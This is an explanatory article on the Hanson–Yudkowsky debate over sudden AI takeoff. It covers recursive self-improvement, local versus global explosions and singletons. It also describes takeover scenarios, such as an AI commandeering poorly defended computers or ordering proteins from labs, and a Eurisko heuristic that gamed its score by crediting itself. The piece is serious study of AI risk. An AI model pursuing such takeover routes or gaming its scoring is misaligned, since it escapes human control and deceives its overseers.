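# The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute over sudden AI takeoff after 2008

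## The 2008 exchange and the 2013 book that collected it

The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate is a dispute over how fast artificial intelligence will go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and how many groups will control it. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky began the debate in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, their shared blog at the time, and have returned to it several times since. By Hanson's account, they agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that hardly any development in history would match its impact. They disagreed about how likely it was that a single AI, written by programmers, would go "suddenly and without warning" from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. These figures come from *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013),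 which collects their posts.

Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. He trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher, partly on AI, before he became an economist. Yudkowsky had no university post. In 2000 he cofounded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. By 2008 his main concern was what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals stay good for people however capable it becomes. Hanson launched Overcoming Bias in late 2006 as a group blog about errors of judgement, with backing from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Yudkowsky became its other main writer. The two argued briefly in June 2008, then almost daily from 12 November to mid-December. In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved his writing to a new site, LessWrong.

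Several terms from the exchange are still in use. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and is called "hard" if very fast and "soft" if gradual. *Foom*, originally a sound effect, is the disputed event in which an AI improves itself so fast that it goes from weak to overwhelmingly powerful in weeks or less. A *local explosion* is a takeoff inside one project that starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, whereas in a global one many projects advance together. The winner of a local explosion might become a *singleton*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for a single agent or organisation that controls the world and has no serious rival. Speed and locality are separate matters, and readers who conflate them can easily misread Hanson.

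### Yudkowsky: an optimiser with no fixed part

Yudkowsky started from the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that reliably hits small targets in a large space of possibilities. Natural selection is an example, since atoms thrown together at random would practically never make a cat, and so is human design. He argued that in both, the part that does the optimising has stayed almost fixed while its products accumulated. Genes generally do not redesign natural selection, and scientists build on earlier discoveries without rewiring their own brains. He allowed a few exceptions, such as sex in evolution and writing and science in human history, where a product slightly improved the process itself, and he thought that history ran faster after each.

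Yudkowsky used the term *recursive self-improvement* for a loop in which an AI uses its abilities to improve those same abilities, then repeats the step from the higher level. An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no fixed part, unlike human researchers, whose brains stay the same. He compared the difference to reinvesting interest. If a bondholder spends the income, total earnings grow linearly, y = m·t. If the bondholder buys more bonds with it, the holdings grow in proportion to their size, dy/dt = m·y, which gives the exponential y = e^(m·t). Human technology already grows roughly exponentially with unimproved brains doing the work. If the improvements also went into the researcher, he expected either a quick stall or a curve much steeper than the present one. A smooth, moderate rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, and he saw no reason to expect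 them.

Yudkowsky cited some evidence from biology. Evolution produced the human brain from an ape's in about five million years under roughly constant selection, so each further step towards human intelligence does not seem to have been exponentially harder than the last. He also argued that an AI improving itself slowly might take over badly defended computers on the internet, or rent them, and every later improvement would then run on thousands of times more hardware. He would not draw a forecast curve from any of this, and near the end of the exchange he wrote that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years. Some of Hanson's criticism was aimed at the much shorter figure of "weeks or less".

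### Hanson: many small innovations, many builders

In Hanson's reading of history, growth runs at a steady exponential rate for a long time and then jumps to a faster one, as it did with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He thought another jump was likely within a century, and that it might leave the world economy doubling every week to month. But he doubted that one project could keep the gains from such a jump to itself. Humans kept their lead over other apes because other apes could not copy them, whereas farmers and industrialists had far smaller leads because their neighbours could.

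Hanson expected the next jump to come from emulations, which he later called *ems*. These are software copies of scanned human brains that their owners can duplicate and run at different speeds. He thought dozens of groups would try to make one once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first group to succeed would have a slow, expensive em, and would have to reduce its cost through many small savings while rivals poached the group's secrets. Hanson found it hard to see how that group could be much more than a year ahead.

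Hanson reasoned similarly about programmed AI. He distinguished a mind's *architecture*, its general design, from its *content*, the specific knowledge and skills it holds, and he believed that most ability comes from content, which many contributors accumulate. Even if someone found twenty deep design insights that each doubled the system's power, the total gain would be a factor of about a million, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough for a takeover. In his closing post he guessed that a takeover needed growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude.

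Yudkowsky answered that two to six orders of magnitude would take an AI from its critical point to molecular nanotechnology, and that the rest would follow. The figures differ in large part because the two men were measuring different things. Hanson meant total capacity to do things, roughly economic output, by which measure the world's population is ten orders of magnitude larger than one person. Yudkowsky meant the improvement an AI needs before it can build tools that do the rest. Neither man supported his figure with a calculation. Hanson's more general objection was that economies are full of loops in which one thing speeds up another, and that these loops nearly always produce ordinary exponential growth because something else in the system gets harder.

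### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson had opened the November posts with an imaginary company, UberTool Corp, which has found tools that help to improve one another in a circle, with tool A useful for improving B, B for improving C, and C for improving A. The company plans to spend millions repeating this cycle, selling a few minor patents but keeping the main improvements to itself, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

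The next day Hanson offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, who argued in a 1962 paper that computers could augment human intellect, including the intellect used to make better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team on that plan for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His team had as strong a head start with self-improving tools as any small group ever had, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its inventions never made it radically productive, even at inventing. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much. Most tools, he wrote, need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

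Yudkowsky replied with a number borrowed from nuclear reactors, *k*, which measures how many units of further improvement one unit of improvement leads to. If *k* is above 1, the process feeds itself, and if it is below 1, the process dies away. His example was an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, applied to its own code. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, and each speedup lets it find another one a fifth as large, the total gain goes from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and never passes 25%. The gains from Engelbart's tools were limited in the same way. The tools made it easier to type and rearrange text, but the hard part of invention happened in people's brains, which the tools could not improve, so an apparent gain of 20% might improve invention by only 2%. The team also bought its chips and electricity from outside, so it could not improve those either.

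Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, was unsure that this settled the matter. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), he granted that writing may take up 2% of research and an AI's own thinking 90%, but asked why the second loop should not fizzle too once the other 10% becomes the bottleneck. A formula in the book, from a summary by the writer Kaj Sotala, makes this worry exact. If a share f of the work becomes n times faster, the whole becomes 1/[(1 − f) + f/n] times faster. As n grows without limit, this factor approaches about 1.02 when f is 0.02 and 10 when f is 0.9. The second gain is much larger, but it is still limited.

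The AI can get past the ceiling by taking over the remaining tenth of the work as well. Häggström asked why a word processor could not do the same. Yudkowsky had in effect already answered him by pointing out that a computer mouse does not design better mice. That seems right, and it makes Engelbart's failure weak evidence about a machine that can do research. But the argument then depends heavily on the assumption that a single project can do nearly all the work of its own improvement in-house.

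### The later rounds

The dispute did not end in December 2008. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* has a list of the main sequels up to 2017.

- **June 2011:** the two men debate in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital.
- **February 2013:** Hanson defends his reliance on the economics of growth in a post called "Foom Debate, Again".
- **April 2013:** Yudkowsky issues a long paper, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", which recasts his case in terms of returns on reinvested intelligence.
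- **September 2013:** MIRI publishes the book edition.
- **2014:** Hanson responds to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with "I Still Don't Get Foom".
- **2017:** Yudkowsky writes "AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate", about a Go-playing program, and Hanson replies.
- **After 2017:** each returns to the subject as newer AI systems appear, mostly in separate essays and interviews.

### The book as a document

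MIRI published the book as a free download on 4 September 2013, according to its announcement, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate is now available as an eBook!* (2013). The following week, MIRI (2013) listed it in its newsletter under "non-math research". Yudkowsky had cofounded MIRI, and its programme made most sense if he was right, so it is fair to ask whether this affected the book's balance.

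The first 55 of the book's 62 chapters present the blog exchange. Hanson wrote 27 of these, about 150 pages, and Yudkowsky wrote 25, about 240 pages. Yudkowsky's chapters are longer because he was laying out a theory from the beginning, while Hanson kept asking him to get to the main argument. The other three are guest posts. Carl Shulman contributed two about ems, in which he challenged Hanson by arguing that if owners can get ems to accept deletion when their skills go out of date, they can also use obedient ems to set up a singleton. The economist James Miller wrote the third, and expected a long gap between the first ems and any intelligence explosion. Many chapters end with selected comments, mostly by Hanson and Yudkowsky, and links to the full threads.

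The foreword mentions only "minor updates, corrections, and additional citations", but the editor also placed some posts out of chronological order. The two posts from June 2008 appear among those from November, directly after Hanson's attempt to state Yudkowsky's argument for him. This makes Yudkowsky's June post read like a considered reply, though his actual reply was a hurried comment. (Hanson's attempt is dated 10 November, which must be a mistake, since it quotes a post from the 18th.) Chapter 32, in which Hanson mocks the idea of a sudden master theory of city design, dates from February 2010 but appears among posts from December 2008, which could not have answered it.

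One title also changed, from "Optimization and the Singularity" to "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed over the word "singularity". Hanson used it for any great jump in growth, including the one brought by farming, and Yudkowsky objected that this nearly assumed the conclusion. The book lists no editor. A commenter on Häggström's review claimed to have edited it, but not to have written the foreword.

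The postscript tilts the book towards Yudkowsky more than any of this does. It opens with a post from each man in favour of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of revival. The transcript of the 2011 debate, two short posts by Hanson and Sotala's summary follow. Yudkowsky's paper comes last and takes up 153 pages, more than a fifth of the volume. It brings his share to about 400 pages, against some 165 for Hanson. The paper postdates Hanson's latest post in the book, so his side includes no reply to it. Hanson's own technical work on growth, including a paper on long-run growth as a series of exponential phases, appears only in footnotes. The biographical notes are also uneven, describing Hanson as an associate professor of economics and Yudkowsky as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement".

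The book represents Hanson's side properly. He has the first four chapters, and his bluntest post, "What Core Argument?", opens the conclusion. The 2008 chapters are a fairly good record of the debate, but the volume as a whole gives Yudkowsky's side more weight, because it presents Hanson's case as a series of blog posts and Yudkowsky's twice, the second time in a later technical report that ends the book.

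Sotala's 57-page summary falls somewhere between the two. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the institute, asked for it in the spring of 2012, and Sotala had a draft by November, according to the LessWrong Wiki. He rearranged the material by topic and labelled his own comments "analysis". The arrangement slightly favours Yudkowsky, since the theory of optimisation comes first and Hanson enters as a sceptic about it, but the comments do not favour him. For instance, Sotala objected that Yudkowsky had distinguished evolution from mere physical processes too loosely. Stars do not evolve, but the matter left by earlier events does shape the stars that form later. An editor's note warns that the summary contains many direct quotations without quotation marks, so it is an unreliable source for either man's exact words.

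### How readers took it

Häggström recommended the book "insistently". He found the summary fair but thought it added very little, which is a harsh judgment of the bottleneck formula. Through most of the book he found Yudkowsky somewhat more convincing, but on who was right he answered "I don't know". He saw Hanson as extending past trends and Yudkowsky as reasoning from mechanisms to things nobody has yet seen. As a statistician, he thought a handful of jumps in growth was too small a data set for Hanson to forecast from. He enjoyed a chapter in which Yudkowsky imagines observers, before humans had done much, scoffing at what brains might achieve. But it also reminded him of cranks who argue that people laughed at Galileo too.

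Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in the George Mason economics department, took a third position. He wrote at Econlib (2013) that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in many places, as Hanson said, but he was surprised that Hanson found it plausible at all. He argued that clever people, even those who study intelligence for a living, do not make themselves steadily cleverer, and that self-reinforcing processes in the real world level off.

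His commenters answered the second point well by noting that a process can level off far above the human range. Yudkowsky had himself allowed for physical limits in 2008. They answered the first point by saying that a program with access to its source code can edit itself, whereas people cannot edit their own brains. This is true, but a case in the book should have made them less confident. Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, could revise its own rules, including the rules for revising rules, and it beat human players to become champion of a war game called Traveller. Then its improvements stopped leading to new ones, and Lenat could not get it going again. Yudkowsky, who told the story, thought it had lacked the kind of abstract insight that lets people skip most of a search.

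## The 2011 debate: a few design insights or a mass of detail

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to Eurisko's failure to keep improving in June 2011, when they debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a New York trading firm. They spent most of their ninety minutes on whether a mind's power comes mainly from its architecture or its content. The transcript in their book dates the debate to 29 June, a Wednesday, which matches the weekday given in Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* on Overcoming Bias (2011). LessWrong Wiki gives "Wednesday June 30", but 30 June was a Thursday.

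### The motion and the vote

According to Hanson's post, the motion was that, compared with the farming and industrial revolutions, first movers in an intelligence explosion "will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world". Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. During the debate, Yudkowsky said he had forgotten the exact wording, and Hanson recalled it as "will soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world", without the "much".

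The motion set a vague standard. Hanson said in his opening that the first farmers accounted for about half of farming's spread and locals who copied them for the other half, while Edinburgh, an early centre of industry, gained only a modest advantage. An AI project that slowly came to control 70% of the world economy would gain a larger advantage than the first farmers or Edinburgh did, without anything like a foom. But Hanson mostly argued against the stronger claim that a machine in a basement could take over the world within weeks, and Yudkowsky defended something close to it.

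Each man spoke for about five minutes, and then they argued freely and took questions. The audience voted on slips of paper at the start and again shortly before the closing statements. Support for the motion, which Yudkowsky defended, fell from 45 votes to 32, and support for Hanson's side fell from 40 to 33. Hanson won by final total and also by net change, having lost fewer votes.

The moderator called the count "highly unscientific" and assumed the twenty missing voters were undecided. This pleased Hanson, who told them, "You should be undecided." But the totals do not show who changed sides and who failed to hand in a second slip.

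Hanson put "won" in quotation marks in his post. He had also beaten his colleague Bryan Caplan in an earlier debate, where the vote went from 42–10 against him to 25–20. He thought the results probably had little to do with him, because contrarians usually "win" such debates. That explanation fits the Caplan debate, where he began with few supporters and many people to win over, but it fits Jane Street less well because he began there with 47% of the votes. The small numbers are a better reason to ignore the Jane Street result.

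### Why the number of insights matters

Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe the scenario he expected. In this scenario, a small team, much like the groups already trying to build general AI, finds some new deep insights and combines them with published ones to build an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. The first version need not beat people at everything. He thought it might do arithmetic immensely faster than a person but scientific research a bit slower.

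After comparing what *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences* treats as understood with what it leaves open, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more insights were missing, each the size of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. "Definitely not one. Not a thousand," he said, and probably not a hundred. He admitted that this was mostly intuition. Later he told Hanson that one or two might be enough, and later still he imagined a private team with five insights while others published another ten. These figures may refer to different quantities, such as the number of insights the whole field lacks and the number one team must find for itself. Yudkowsky did not separate the two, though a local explosion depends mainly on the second.

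He also argued from the size of the genome. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, and he believed at least 90% of it was junk. That would leave at most 75 megabytes for the inherited design of the whole body, and he thought the brain was simpler than Windows Vista. The size of the genome limits what a brain starts with, but not what it learns afterwards. Hanson had attributed the contents of human heads partly to culture and partly to millions of years of animal ancestry, and the genome argument counts only against the second part.

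In his post, Hanson restated the issue as how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. He wrote that Yudkowsky could be right only if there were many such insights and an AI built on one of them could find the next faster than all the other research teams together. By repeating this, the AI would have to become so good at thinking in general that within a few weeks it went from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than everyone else combined.

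An audience member asked how the number of insights affects whether a takeoff is local. Hanson replied that if thirty things matter, one team may have thirty that its rivals lack, but the rivals will have thirty of their own, and both sets will leak. If only one thing matters, one team is likely to have it for a while when nobody else does. Another questioner asked whether a series of improvements, each making the next easier, would soon look like one or two big ones. Hanson answered that a programming language with many users improves faster than one with few. He thought an isolated machine would need a huge advantage to make up for having nobody else to improve it.

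### Chimpanzees and the city in the desert

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a small change in architecture can matter enormously was the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The two lines separated about five million years ago, which he considered too recent for evolution to have built complex new machinery. They share about 95% of their DNA and have nearly the same brain areas, although the human brain is about four times as large. Chimpanzees know some things that humans don't, such as how to fish for ants with a branch, but this extra knowledge doesn't make them better than humans at any science.

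Yudkowsky cited Kanzi to show that upbringing does not close the gap between apes and humans either. Kanzi, a bonobo whom Yudkowsky called a chimpanzee, picked up human skills as an infant by watching researchers try to teach his mother. His abilities were remarkable, but he did not become a scientist. Yudkowsky compared this to dialling a telephone number, where getting 90% of the digits right does not connect you to 90% of the person. He expected one AI project to cross a similar threshold while the others were still just below it.

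Hanson agreed that something important had happened to humans, but he thought it was gaining the ability to build up culture. Language let people pass on insights precisely, and free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for what they learned. In his view, culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and then very large ones. Chimpanzees could not copy this, as he had argued in 2008, and they could not work with humans either.

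This is a good alternative account of why humans won, but it concedes part of Yudkowsky's argument, because if a modest difference in brains or bodies made culture possible, it had an enormous effect. Hanson's stronger reply was to ask, "how many more of those are there?" One threshold in the past does not show that others lie ahead, and a brain in a box would have to find some that the rest of the world had missed.

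In his other, weaker reply, Hanson suggested that chimpanzees are useless in human society mainly because nobody has domesticated them, and that they are intelligent enough for many simple jobs. Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists. Hanson said that laboratories have many roles that require little intelligence, which does not answer the question.

To support his view, Hanson compared the brain to New York. Anyone can find faults in the city's plan, such as misplaced roads and subways. He asked the audience to imagine someone building a better-planned city in the empty desert and inviting the world to move there. He predicted that few people would go, because a city is good mainly because large numbers of people do many specific things there, and he thought a mind was good in the same way. In his 2010 post about cities, he had cited an estimate that the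 land in and around New York was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, and added that nobody understood at a deep level why the city worked so well.

Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job. He also pointed out that an AI could copy much of what people know from the internet, whereas a new city cannot copy New York's inhabitants. The analogy with New York therefore works only if a machine needs a great deal of knowledge before it can learn from what it copies. Hanson believed this, and his main authority for it was Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko.

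### Yudkowsky's six reasons

Four days after the debate, Hanson listed six reasons Yudkowsky had given for thinking that powerful architectural insights remain undiscovered, and answered each one. The last column gives a judgement of each answer.

| Yudkowsky's reason | Hanson's reply | How well the reply works |
|---|---|---|
| People who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others | Clever people marrying one another, skills that support each other, or general brain chemistry could cause this | Meets the argument |
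| People make many systematic errors in reasoning | Minds trade accuracy for speed and cost, and cheaper computing will buy accuracy without a new design | Offers another explanation |
| Humans completely dominated chimpanzees | Humans accumulated culture, and chimpanzees could not copy it | Offers another explanation and concedes a threshold |
| Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists | People with low IQs cannot reach the top levels of society either, and chimpanzees will not take orders | Mostly misses the argument |
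| The invention of science allowed progress in many fields | Science needed enough people in contact with each other, and no change to the brain | Meets half of the argument |
| Researchers on general AI work on architecture and share little content | They are a small group, and their interests do not show that architecture brings large gains | Meets the argument |

Hanson's reply that differences in IQ are not differences in architecture succeeds partly because of an argument Yudkowsky had made himself. Suppose a piece of mental machinery needs ten genes, and half the population has each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, so evolution cannot build complex machinery that way, and almost everyone must have the same basic design. Yudkowsky used IQ only to show that intelligence does not divide into many small independent parts, and he called the evidence "pretty weak".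 But he returned to IQ when Hanson said that employees are useful largely because they have learned a particular job. Yudkowsky answered that the traders' firm would probably fall in the rankings if its staff had IQs thirty points lower, and that thirty points is tiny compared with a change in brain areas.

Neither man had much evidence about errors in reasoning. Yudkowsky's example was the Wason selection task, in which people must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if there is an even number on one side, there is a vowel on the other". Most people fail to turn over the card showing a consonant. He took failures like this as proof of a bad design with a lot of room for improvement. Hanson may be right that the errors are a trade-off that saves time or energy, but he did not show that they do. Yudkowsky also did not show that a mind without them would be far more powerful.

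Hanson's reply about science counts against the idea that progress required a new kind of brain. But Yudkowsky also argued that a single general method, such as experiment, can speed up learning in both chemistry and biology. Hanson wrote that people had "probably" tried similar things many times before on too small a scale. That would make the method itself less important, but he gave no examples.

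Hanson's list omits two of Yudkowsky's arguments, one of which was about hardware speed. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the laptop on the table ran at two billion cycles a second. A machine that did the brain's work a million times faster would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds and cover the time since Socrates in about 21 hours (Yudkowsky mistakenly said eight). Hanson excluded this advantage because every AI team can buy the same chips. But a team gets this advantage only once it has a program that can think, so the first team to write one would benefit first. The exclusion is justified only if several teams succeed at nearly the same time, which was the point in dispute.

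Yudkowsky's other argument was that a group's ability grows more slowly than its size. Four chimpanzees cannot compete with one human, and he said that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of papers but not the amount of progress. A single mind that could enlarge itself might therefore gain much more than a society gains by adding people. Hanson answered that about 70% of world income pays for human beings, but that nobody knows how much of this pays for general thinking and how much for specific knowledge. This does not address the argument about scale, although Yudkowsky's evidence for that argument came mostly from one comparison between species.

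### Hanson's five reasons

Hanson then gave five reasons to think that powerful architectural insights are rare. He began with research on innovation, which finds that most value comes from many small improvements. Broad innovations are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Locomotives, for example, became faster and more efficient in small steps. Since "intelligence" covers nearly every mental task, one insight that improved all of it would be extremely unusual. This reason is the strongest of the five because it draws on thousands of cases. Yudkowsky replied that he too expected small steps, but only after some large early ones. The locomotive example is consistent with this, since the small steps came after someone had built a working locomotive.

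The second reason came from population history. Whatever first set humans apart made the number of people the land could support grow faster, but did not immediately raise it. The same was true of farming and industry. Hanson concluded that any gains in brain architecture must have worked mainly by helping innovations spread. But a brain that produced more innovations would also raise the growth rate, so his conclusion goes further than the evidence supports.

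His third reason was the experience of older AI researchers, who tend to see each new architecture as a rearrangement of old ones. During the debate he also cited a panel of AAAI, the main American AI society, that had found an explosive takeoff implausible, and he called this the consensus among senior researchers. Yudkowsky said he could name researchers who disagreed and asked to see a poll. The older researchers' experience fits either view, since a field that lacked a few crucial ideas would also keep rearranging the ones it had.

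The fourth reason was Lenat's own conclusion from Eurisko. In the fifth, Hanson argued that most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, and that most recent ones came from combining many small contributions. He cited Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February. Watson supports his emphasis on detail, but the point about hardware fits his position less well, because old methods that improve with cheaper chips may need neither new architecture nor a mass of hand-made parts. Later AI systems tested this possibility.

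### Eurisko and Cyc

Both men respected Eurisko, and each thought its history supported his position. Lenat's previous program, AM, had found mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of code. Its results worsened as the code grew from a couple of lines to half a page. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed AM's limits to its inability to find new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the fields it opened up. Lenat designed Eurisko to look for heuristics as well.

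At first this hardly worked. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that each heuristic was a large block of code, and that nearly every change made it useless. Over six years he divided the blocks into small labelled slots, each for one kind of test or action, and the average piece of code shrank from sixty lines to three. The same operations then began to produce valuable rules. The program also needed a new kind of slot for about every seven new heuristics.

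In the Traveller war game tournament that Eurisko won, players designed fleets of up to a hundred ships, with about fifty choices for each ship. Eurisko used 1,300 hours of computer time to simulate battles and draw lessons from them. Most opponents entered about twenty large ships with huge guns, while Eurisko entered 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. It won in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat thought it had found loopholes in the rulebook rather than real principles of naval design. He even thought its lack of common sense had helped, because it had few preconceptions about what a fleet should look like.

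Lenat helped Eurisko win. He went through its work about every twelve hours, deleting bad heuristics and rewarding good ones, and he credited himself with 60% of the victory and the program with 40%. He had also let the program edit its own control code so that it could improve the way it worked, but its changes always caused bugs. One heuristic earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat eventually had to stop the program from changing some code. Eurisko was therefore further from recursive self-improvement than Yudkowsky's 2008 description suggests, and its failure is weak evidence about a program that could improve itself without human help.

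Yudkowsky had blamed the failure on a lack of abstract insight. Hanson followed Lenat, who came to think that Eurisko had too little knowledge. The 1983 paper fits neither explanation neatly. In it, Lenat concluded that representing knowledge suitably matters even more than finding new heuristics. Representation is closer to architecture than to content, but he had improved it through years of small adjustments, which is how Hanson expected progress to happen. Ten years later, in a passage that Hanson quoted in 2008, Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wrote that representation and architecture can take a project only so far, and called content the bottleneck. Hanson was therefore relying on Lenat's later opinion, not on the diagnosis Lenat published while Eurisko was still running.

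Lenat acted on that opinion with Cyc, which he started in 1984. His staff wrote common-sense facts by hand in a logical language, and he expected the system to begin learning by reading once it knew enough. In 2008 Hanson praised the "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" of its knowledge. Yudkowsky answered that almost all of it was fake. He argued that a chess program would play just as well if someone replaced every English word in it with a random symbol, but Cyc would be left with little beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson replied that the same replacement would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation. That is a fair objection to the test, though a person could still see and act, and Cyc could do neither.

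At Jane Street, Yudkowsky said that Lenat had expected Cyc to take off once it had enough knowledge, and that it "totally didn't". Hanson said that nobody had known how much would be enough. In his post he added that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. But if nobody stated how much knowledge was needed, almost no failure could count against the theory. Yudkowsky complained that each further year without success made the theory less believable.

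The following years supported Yudkowsky's view of Cyc. Liu, in *Cyc*, estimated that it cost $200 million and 2,000 person-years over forty years, for 30 million rules, and found no evidence of general intelligence. *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) quotes Liu's conclusion that the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting never came. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, was kinder, and credited Lenat with being the first to try really hard to make this kind of AI work. Cyc's failure shows that a very large stock of hand-written facts did not give a machine the ability to learn more, but it does not show that content is unimportant. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* took Hanson's admiration for Cyc as a sign that his theory ruled out deep learning, but believing that content is important does not require believing that people must type it in.

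### What each man granted

Hanson began by granting that there was "a chance he's right" and that somebody should work on the scenario, and he was content for that person to be Yudkowsky. But he objected to people treating it as the most likely scenario, and he worried that its appeal as a story drew attention away from other disruptive possibilities, such as ems.

Hanson also accepted that minds could become far more powerful than human ones. When a questioner imagined a room-sized object brought back from a thousand years in the future, Hanson had "no doubt" that it could be used to take over the world. Another questioner objected that even a very fast mind would have to wait for mines and factories. Yudkowsky replied that it could email DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order and deliver them in 72 hours. Hanson agreed that a box with as much mental capacity as the rest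 of civilisation could do a great deal, but he wanted to know how it would get that capacity. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson kept switching between denying that such a large gain was possible and denying that one project would make it. By the end, Hanson was clearly defending the second position.

Hanson made his most specific concession about ems, or brain emulations. An em that is almost right does not work at all, and one that works has everything its human original knew. If computing were already cheap when a group completed the first em, that group could quickly make many fast copies, and Hanson admitted that this was much closer to what Yudkowsky feared. He thought it unlikely, because he expected computing still to be expensive then. But he had accepted that a group could gain a local advantage by crossing a threshold, without any great insight into architecture.

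Yudkowsky also conceded a point about ems. He cited Carl Shulman's argument that a company whose ems ran 10% faster would soon capture the whole market. Yudkowsky himself mentioned a study that contradicted this, in which some factories were five times as productive as others and the worst still took ten years to go out of business. Hanson, who had blogged about the study a few days earlier, said that a small lead in one respect is rarely decisive because competitors differ in so many others. Yudkowsky conceded the point "in real life, but only because the market is inefficient". This concession means that a small lead would not quickly give a company control of a market, but it does not affect his main argument, which was about a very large lead in the ability to think. The study also poses some difficulty for Hanson, because factories that remain a fifth as productive as the best ones for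 years are evidently not copying them very quickly.

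## Growth history or causal models: the argument over method in 2013

At Jane Street both men had appealed to the same few events, such as the arrival of farming and the split between humans and chimpanzees, and drawn opposite lessons from them. In 2012 and 2013 they argued about what people could infer from such events about a self-improving AI. Yudkowsky began the argument in June 2012 with a comment on LessWrong. He was tired of arguments that X is like Y, Y did Z, and so X will do Z. Everybody has a favourite *reference class*, the set of past cases they use to forecast a new one, and in his experience such arguments turned into "reference class tennis" or ended with "I'm taking my reference class and going home."

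Yudkowsky gave three examples. One writer expected AI to be like nature "red in tooth and claw", arguing that evolution will go on as long as physics does. The inventor Ray Kurzweil grouped AI with the technologies that improve at the pace of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and expected it to benefit people as they had. Hanson's "one true analogy" was with farming and industry. Yudkowsky found Bostrom easier to argue with because both would suppose that someone built a particular system and then try to work out what it would do.

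### Hanson's weak prior

Hanson quoted the complaint at the start of his February 2013 post "Foom Debate, Again", reprinted in his book with Yudkowsky, and said it did not describe him well. He did not believe in "some hidden natural law" that made all great changes alike. But a foom would be a large, sudden and lasting rise in the growth rate of the world's overall capacity, like those that came with humans, farming and industry. He thought these three events offered "a useful, if weak, data-driven prior", meaning a starting estimate made before looking at the details of the new case.

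Hanson repeated that the gains had spread more equally with each jump, as people got better at sharing innovations. He added that such jumps are rare. Dozens of other factors had come and gone over the same few million years without producing one. He granted that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor and might make a difference. But he still thought one more factor was unlikely to produce a foom, unless we had reason to think it unusually powerful from what we know about the causes of growth.

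Hanson wanted to judge the case for a foom, or sudden AI takeoff, using concepts that a large community of researchers had already tested on related problems, and he thought most of them should come from the economics of growth. Yudkowsky saw a foom as a change in the "basic" structure of the world's best optimisation process, comparable to the start of natural selection. Hanson answered that nearly all growth, biological or economic, can be called optimisation, and that the argument therefore depended on Yudkowsky's judgement of what counts as basic.

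This position is reasonable, but it supports Hanson's case less than he needed. Three jumps among sixty factors, for example, would be one in twenty, well above the 1% chance of a foom he had allowed in 2008, though the two figures are not strictly comparable because a jump in growth need not be local. He did not list the factors, so nobody can check the count. The trend toward more equal gains bears most directly on whether one project could take over, but it is based on three data points.

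### Where the outside view works

Two months later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) contrasted two approaches to forecasting. Taking the *outside view* means forecasting from the record of similar past cases and ignoring whatever seems special about this one, while taking the *inside view* means building the forecast from the details of the case.

Psychologists have good evidence for the outside view in everyday planning, which Yudkowsky cites in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). In one experiment, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who simply named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to complete an essay ten days ahead of the deadline but completed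 it one day ahead. They remembered completing earlier essays one day ahead too, so they would have predicted more accurately by relying only on that memory.

Yudkowsky accepted all of this, and said he would happily bet against a student who insisted that this time would be different. The same person with the same habits is doing the same kind of task, so past essays are a good guide to the next one. He denied that the result carried over to self-improving AI, which differs from farming and industry more than one essay differs from another. The experiments do not show that a forecaster with only a few, very different cases should ignore every other argument.

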